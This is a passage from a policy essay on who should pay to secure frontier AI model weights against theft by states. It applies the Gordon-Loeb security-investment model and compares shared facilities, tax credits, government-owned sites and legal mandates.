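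Such a company might rent space in a shared secure facility. If it needed one megawatt to run its model and built its own version of the small facility in the worked example, added security would still cost about $82 million a year, because about $81.5 million of that design's cost barely depends on the number of racks. If ten tenants shared the 10-megawatt facility, each would pay about $8.9 million a year for security and $8.5 million for ordinary computing, a total of $17.4 million instead of about $91 million.

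Sharing makes the site harder to defend, though. RAND's design relies on fixed software and very few visitors, whereas ten tenants would bring ten sets of software and ten groups of staff. A thief who got in might also reach ten models instead of one. But Jeffrey argues that concentrating the work in fewer places makes security easier, because some companies would remain relatively weak even if all of them had to aim for SL5. A shared site probably makes sense if each tenant has its own room and isolated machines, and the alternative is ten badly protected sites.

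A rented facility of this kind would run only finished models, so it would not protect a start-up's training or research. A university laboratory with a budget of $10 million a year could not afford the rent. Its researchers would probably have to query a protected model through the developer's interface, or work as visitors at the developer's site.

### How much a company would choose to spend

The best-known economic model of this choice comes from *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002). A company has some information to protect and decides how much to add to its existing security. The model uses five quantities:

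- *λ* is the money the company would lose in a breach.
- *t* is the probability that somebody attacks.
- *v* is the probability that an attack succeeds without further spending.
- *z* is the amount the company spends on additional security.
- *S*(*z*, *v*) is the probability that an attack succeeds after that spending.

The expected loss without new spending is *vtλ*. The company chooses *z* to make its net benefit as large as possible:

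$$[\,v - S(z,v)\,]\,t\lambda - z$$

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar reduces the chance of a breach by less than the dollar before. The company should therefore keep spending until one more dollar would reduce its expected loss by only one dollar. For two broad families of functions relating spending to the chance of a breach, they proved that the best amount is always below 1/*e* (about 37 percent) of the expected loss, and often much less.

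One member of the first family is

$$S = \frac{v}{1+\alpha z}$$

where *α* measures how much protection a dollar buys. Setting the marginal benefit equal to one dollar gives the best amount to spend:

$$z^* = \frac{\sqrt{\alpha v t \lambda} - 1}{\alpha}$$

If the result is negative, the company should spend nothing. For this function the share never exceeds 25 percent.

Suppose, for illustration, that over five years there is a 50 percent chance that a leading state tries to steal a company's weights, and that the attempt would succeed 80 percent of the time. Suppose also that the first $10 billion of extra security would halve that success rate, so *α* is 0.1 per billion dollars. The best decision then depends on how much the company would lose:

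| Company's loss from a theft | Expected loss without new spending | Best amount to spend | Share of expected loss | Chance that an attack still succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $8 billion | Nothing | 0% | 80% |
| $50 billion | $20 billion | $4.1 billion | 21% | 57% |
| $100 billion | $40 billion | $10 billion | 25% | 40% |
| $400 billion | $160 billion | $30 billion | 19% | 20% |

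Even a company with $400 billion at stake would accept a one-in-five chance that an attack succeeds, because lowering that chance further would cost more than it saved.

The 37 percent limit can also show how large a loss would justify SL5. At the middle estimate, five years of added security cost about $13.5 billion. If the limit holds, spending that much is worthwhile only when the expected loss is above $37 billion. With the probabilities in the example, a theft would have to cost the company at least $92 billion, about a quarter of Anthropic's February valuation.

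A theft would probably not cost the company that much. The company would still have the model and its customers, many of whom would not pay to use a copy stolen by a foreign intelligence service. Newer models would replace the stolen one within a year or so. The loss could be much larger if a rival used the copy to catch up commercially for good, or if customers and regulators lost confidence in the company. A board could reasonably conclude that stronger protection is worthwhile but SL5 is not.

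More vulnerable information doesn't always deserve more spending. Gordon and Loeb also studied a family of functions in which very vulnerable information is extremely expensive to protect. In one of their examples, the company should spend nothing if an attack's chance of success is below about 10 percent or above about 70 percent. They mention a company's plan to sell one of its businesses. So many people may know about the plan that monitoring them all isn't worthwhile. A training method that 2,000 employees could explain from memory poses a similar problem. That gives some support to Miles Brundage's advice to protect the weights and accept more risk with research secrets.

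### When the 37 percent limit fails

The 37 percent figure, sometimes quoted as a general rule for security budgets, depends on assumptions that fit SL5 poorly. Gordon and Loeb assume that a company can buy a little more security for a little more money, but SL5 requires large fixed expenses before any of it works. In the example with a $100 billion loss, spending $10 billion leaves the company $10 billion better off. If it first had to spend $6 billion on tools and chip designs that brought no protection by themselves, it would still gain $4 billion, and its total spending would be $16 billion, or 40 percent of the expected loss. If the fixed expense were above $10 billion, the company should buy no extra security.

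The limit can fail without fixed costs too. Gordon and Loeb left open whether it applied beyond the functions they had studied, and Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it did not. He considered threats that a company can remove entirely by spending an amount *b*:

$$S = v\left(1-\frac{z}{b}\right)^k \quad \text{for } z<b$$

The best amount to spend can approach 50 percent of the expected loss as *k* falls towards 2. When *k* is below 2, the function breaks one of the original model's smoothness conditions, one that Willemson considered unnecessary. As *k* approaches 1, the best amount can approach 100 percent of the expected loss. This is because every dollar then reduces the risk by nearly the same amount, so if the first dollar is worth spending, almost all the others are too.

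The original assumptions may fit protection against states even less well. An attacker needs only one way in, so closing nine of ten gaps might achieve little until the tenth is closed too. In that case, the last dollars spent would buy more protection than the first. A company would do best to buy either nearly all of SL5 or very little of it, and a budget set at some percentage of the expected loss could be the worst choice.

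Gordon and Loeb also say their model isn't meant for national assets or catastrophic losses. It assumes a company considers a small chance of ruin no worse than a certain small loss with the same expected value. Most owners would pay extra to avoid ruin, so they would spend more on security than the formula gives.

The probabilities are another weakness, since nobody knows *t* or *v* for a frontier developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but this does not show that the risk is low. If five developers had each been worth attacking for four years, the absence of confirmed thefts in those 20 company-years would be consistent, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a yearly chance of up to about 14 percent that a given company suffers a confirmed theft. If only one theft in five became public, a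 given company's yearly chance of any theft could be as high as 70 percent.

Jeffrey thinks most state attacks go undetected, because most targets in leaked records from the US National Security Agency never appeared in public reports. In 2024 he expected that a state had already stolen some model weights. He gave no direct evidence, and a company can hardly budget based on a suspicion. But the lack of confirmed thefts is a poor reason to assume that the probability of theft is close to zero.

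### Losses that fall on other people

A company deciding what to spend on security counts its own losses, but much of the damage from a theft could fall on others. Sella Nevo's proposal for the Institute for Progress gives the example of a foreign state planting a back door in an AI system for use in a future war. The developer's profits wouldn't suffer in peacetime, so it has little commercial reason to pay for prevention. ProtoThema describes a newer worry that the most powerful models could solve the mathematical problems behind some existing encryption. A thief might then read banking or diplomatic messages, harming banks and governments. US authorities say this risk is neither immediate nor widespread.

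Suppose that the theft in the earlier example causes $100 billion of damage, of which $20 billion falls on the company. The best amount to spend on security is $10 billion if all the damage is counted, but nothing if the company counts only its own share. The other $80 billion is an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (Council of Economic Advisers, 2018) concludes that such costs can make it rational for private companies to spend less on security than would be best for society.

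Competition also discourages companies from spending on security. The middle estimate assumes that SL5 would set research back five weeks a year. A company with a three-month lead would lose it in about two and a half years if it adopted SL5 and its rival did not. If both adopted it, neither would gain on the other. This may be why Anthropic and Google DeepMind both recommend higher security levels for the whole industry. When Nevo wrote his proposal, DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

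Customers might reward a more secure company if they could recognise one. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a 2024 paper from the Bank of Canada, models companies whose clients can't see how much the companies spend on security. The companies spend too little, even though they can try to attract clients by signalling their investment. In the model, a legal minimum for security spending corrects this, and so does a law that makes companies bear losses that would otherwise fall on their clients. Liability would work less well for stolen AI models, because many of the victims would not be clients and the damage could exceed everything the developer owns.

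Companies can also spend too much on the wrong kind of security. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models an attacker who chooses the target with the best combination of value and vulnerability, so a company can protect itself by being harder to attack than the others, but this only moves the attack to another company. In this model, companies overspend on outdoing each other's defences and underspend on sharing warning signs, which would help all of them.

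That result matters for frontier AI because the leading models are often similar. A state that wants a model of roughly this quality can take it from whichever developer is easiest to steal from. If one company reaches SL5 and another stays at SL3, the first has protected its own property, but the state may get nearly as much from the second. The public benefit of one company's spending is therefore small until the others follow.

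Together, these incentives support Jeffrey's view that commercial pressure might bring companies to SL3, and perhaps some to SL4, but is very unlikely to bring any to SL5. The anonymous ratings from December 2026 fit his view. They put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, even though Anthropic had tens of billions of dollars in revenue. But the companies may also have lacked time or staff with the right skills.

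### What money can't buy

A developer with an unlimited budget would still need a government's help to meet some of SL5's requirements. Security clearances need a government sponsor, and employment law restricts what a private employer may ask applicants. Nevo wants US agencies to design a screening process for AI staff. He acknowledges that this may require exceptions to employment law. The rules on nuclear plants offer a precedent for such exceptions.

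Companies also can't buy classified knowledge of what foreign hackers can do. The experts who spoke to the *Financial Times* gave this as a reason for closer co-operation with the government, according to ProtoThema. Nevo proposes that US intelligence agencies collect information on threats to AI systems and clear more company staff to read it. Without that information, a developer might spend hundreds of millions of dollars on shielding against a method that no state uses and remain exposed to one that several states use.

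Realistic testing is just as hard to buy. A company can hire people to attack its systems, but Jeffrey points out that they can't legally do what a state would do, such as threaten employees or break into a supplier the company doesn't own. Nevo proposes that the National Security Agency, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every quarter, using software flaws that nobody else knows about. Without such a test, a developer would have little basis for claiming SL5.

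Trusted suppliers take years to develop, and one customer's orders may not be enough to create them. Nevo suggests official lists of approved suppliers, investment in domestic production and a reserve of critical parts similar to the US oil reserve. He also wants the government to release some of the anti-tampering technology it has so far kept to itself, which companies can't currently buy at any price.

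Government help also has limits. Jeffrey recounts how Chinese hackers stole many of the designs for the F-35 fighter, partly by breaking into less secure contractors and moving from them to others, although the US had by his account spent more than $50 billion on the aircraft's intellectual property. Chinese hackers also stole 22 million US personnel records, including the forms on which applicants for clearances disclose debts and relationships. Government vetting of an AI company's staff would put the same kind of information about them into government files. Jeffrey thinks the government has the best attackers, but that most of the best defenders work for technology companies.

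A developer needs less help if it wants to protect less. A company that built only RAND's small facility for finished models would probably still want intelligence and government testing, but it would have fewer people to vet and fewer parts to check than a research site with 2,000 staff.

### Leaving the bill with companies and their customers

The simplest arrangement is for each developer to pay and recover what it can from its customers. If Anthropic passed on the full cost in the middle estimate, its prices would rise by about 4 percent. The 50-megawatt company would have to raise its prices by 38 percent to do the same. A 4 percent rise seems bearable for most customers, but a rival that skipped the spending could undercut Anthropic and would also release new models sooner.

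Companies can reduce the bill by protecting their riskiest models first. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes stronger default security for models that companies use internally and that are more dangerous than the best model they sell, such as versions without safeguards used for testing and models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. The proposed security would protect them at least against the attackers that SL4 should stop. Some of these models need few machines and few users, so a facility costing around $89 million a year might hold them. OpenAI's policy already includes a similar principle for models that reach its highest danger threshold, but gives little detail about the added security.

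The essay also argues that the companies and their wealthy employees could pay for research into better security and share the results. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26 percent of OpenAI, has committed an initial $25 billion to philanthropy. The worked example assumes $2 billion for shared research and development, which is 8 percent of that commitment. OpenAI and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public good against profit and so approve such spending, though shareholders in a listed company may still press them to spend less.

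The advantage of relying on companies is that people who know their own systems make the decisions. But this approach does not address the losses a theft would cause others, and companies keep up voluntary efforts only as long as they feel secure in their lead.

### Tax credits

A tax credit would make taxpayers share the cost without giving the government control. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *AI Security Tax Incentive*, proposes a 25 percent credit for investment in AI security research and responsible development. A company would qualify only if it spent more than in the previous year, published its findings with sensitive parts removed, and maintained a public safety policy. The credit would end after ten years.

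The credit would suit shared research better than a secure site. If the whole $2 billion of research and development in the example qualified, the credit would be worth $500 million. Guards and concrete don't clearly count as research, and even if they did, a credit can only cover money that a company spends. That leaves out delay and lost computing, which make up 69 percent of the middle estimate. A 25 percent credit on everything else would be worth about $208 million a year, or 8 percent of that estimate. The requirement to exceed the previous year's spending would also exclude a developer that paid for most of its equipment in one year and then kept its budget steady.

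One objection to any such credit is that it rewards companies for what they would have done anyway, which ARI's spending rule partly addresses. The wrong subsidy can also discourage companies from seeking the highest levels of protection. *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System via a Stepwise Extension* (Kanai and Matsuura, 2026) models a planned Japanese system that publishes ratings of companies' security, from three to five stars. In the paper's simulations, large subsidies for the three-star level can keep companies from moving beyond it, because the next level looks less attractive by comparison.

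A government subsidy for SL4 alone could lead a company to choose it over SL5. Suppose that over five years SL4 costs $5 billion and lowers an attack's chance of success from 80 to 60 percent, while SL5 costs $13.5 billion and lowers it to 30 percent. The company sees a 50 percent chance of an attack and would lose $70 billion if it succeeded. SL4 would leave the company an expected $2 billion better off and SL5 $4 billion, so it would choose SL5. If the government paid $4 billion towards SL4 alone, the expected gain from SL4 would rise to $6 billion and the company would choose SL4 instead. The government can avoid this by giving at least as much to companies that go on to SL5.

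Tax credits also favour profitable companies. A start-up that owes no tax gets nothing from an ordinary credit until it makes a profit, unless the government pays the credit out in cash.

### Government-owned facilities

Nevo proposes that the government spend tens of billions of dollars on SL5 sites that it would own and run with private partners. The government could guard the sites with its own forces, give staff security clearances and test the defences. Small developers could use the sites without paying the fixed costs, and taxpayers would pay for security that mostly benefits the public.

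A government with physical control over the most powerful models could abuse that control. Jeffrey, who favours heavy government involvement, says he is quite worried about a state monopoly on the technology and wants new ways to hold the government accountable. In response to such concerns, Nevo proposes starting with research, small pilots and tools that industry could also use, and moving models to government sites only if they become strategically important. Private operation of those sites, as at the US national laboratories, would also leave companies some influence, but the government, as the owner, could still decide who enters.

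Taxpayers may also ask why they should pay to protect companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. To address this, the government could charge rent at the public site, with large developers paying the full cost of their space and start-ups or universities with dangerous models paying less. The government would still bear the risk that companies would build their own sites and leave the public one half empty.

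A public project might also move slowly. Jeffrey mentions bureaucracy and government salary limits, which make it hard to hire the best engineers. Hiring through a private operator would help with salaries but less with procurement and approvals. A shared site that opened three years late could hold outdated chips.

### A legal duty on all developers

A law that required every developer of high-risk models to reach the same level would remove the advantage of spending less than a rival. Mitch and colleagues compare this with three weaker arrangements and rate each by judgement:

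| Arrangement | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Keeps the burden on industry low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Low |
| Approval as a condition of selling to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government co-operation | Low | Low | High |

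Only the government-enforced standards in this comparison are explicitly intended to stop theft by states. Congress would create an institute within the Department of Commerce with power to inspect companies, test their defences and suspend operations that broke the rules. A rule requiring security approval for federal sales would affect only companies that wanted those sales, and some of them would give up the sales if the requirements were too strict. A company might also lose less by giving up government customers than by giving up five weeks of research a year, so a purchasing rule would probably not get a reluctant company to meet SL5.

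The strongest argument against a legal duty is that it could protect the largest companies from competition. The 50-megawatt developer's ordinary bill would rise by 61 percent, compared with 26 percent for its much larger rival. Exempting small companies would be a mistake if they held equally dangerous models, because thieves would target them first. Mitch and colleagues recommend matching the requirements to the risk and to what a company can manage. A sensible law would base the duty on what a model can do, exempt most start-ups, and offer the few others a place in a shared facility.

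A duty would also slow research in the country that imposed it, while foreign developers carried on. Whether the country lost its lead would depend on how much theft the duty prevented. Dario Amodei says US models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a theft gave away the whole lead, a duty that delayed research by five weeks a year would be worthwhile once it reduced the yearly chance of a theft by about 10 percentage points for a 12-month lead, or 19 points for a six-month lead. The real threshold is higher, because stealing a model doesn't give the thief the knowledge to build the next one. SL5 could plausibly achieve such a reduction if states are trying to steal models and often succeed, but there is no public evidence of how often they do.

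Making the duty depend on a danger threshold would limit the slowdown. Companies would have to prepare in advance, which costs money but takes little research time, and would work under the strict rules only once a model crossed the threshold. A company would have good reason to delay concluding that a model had crossed it, so the law would need an outside evaluator to make that judgment, with access to models before their release.
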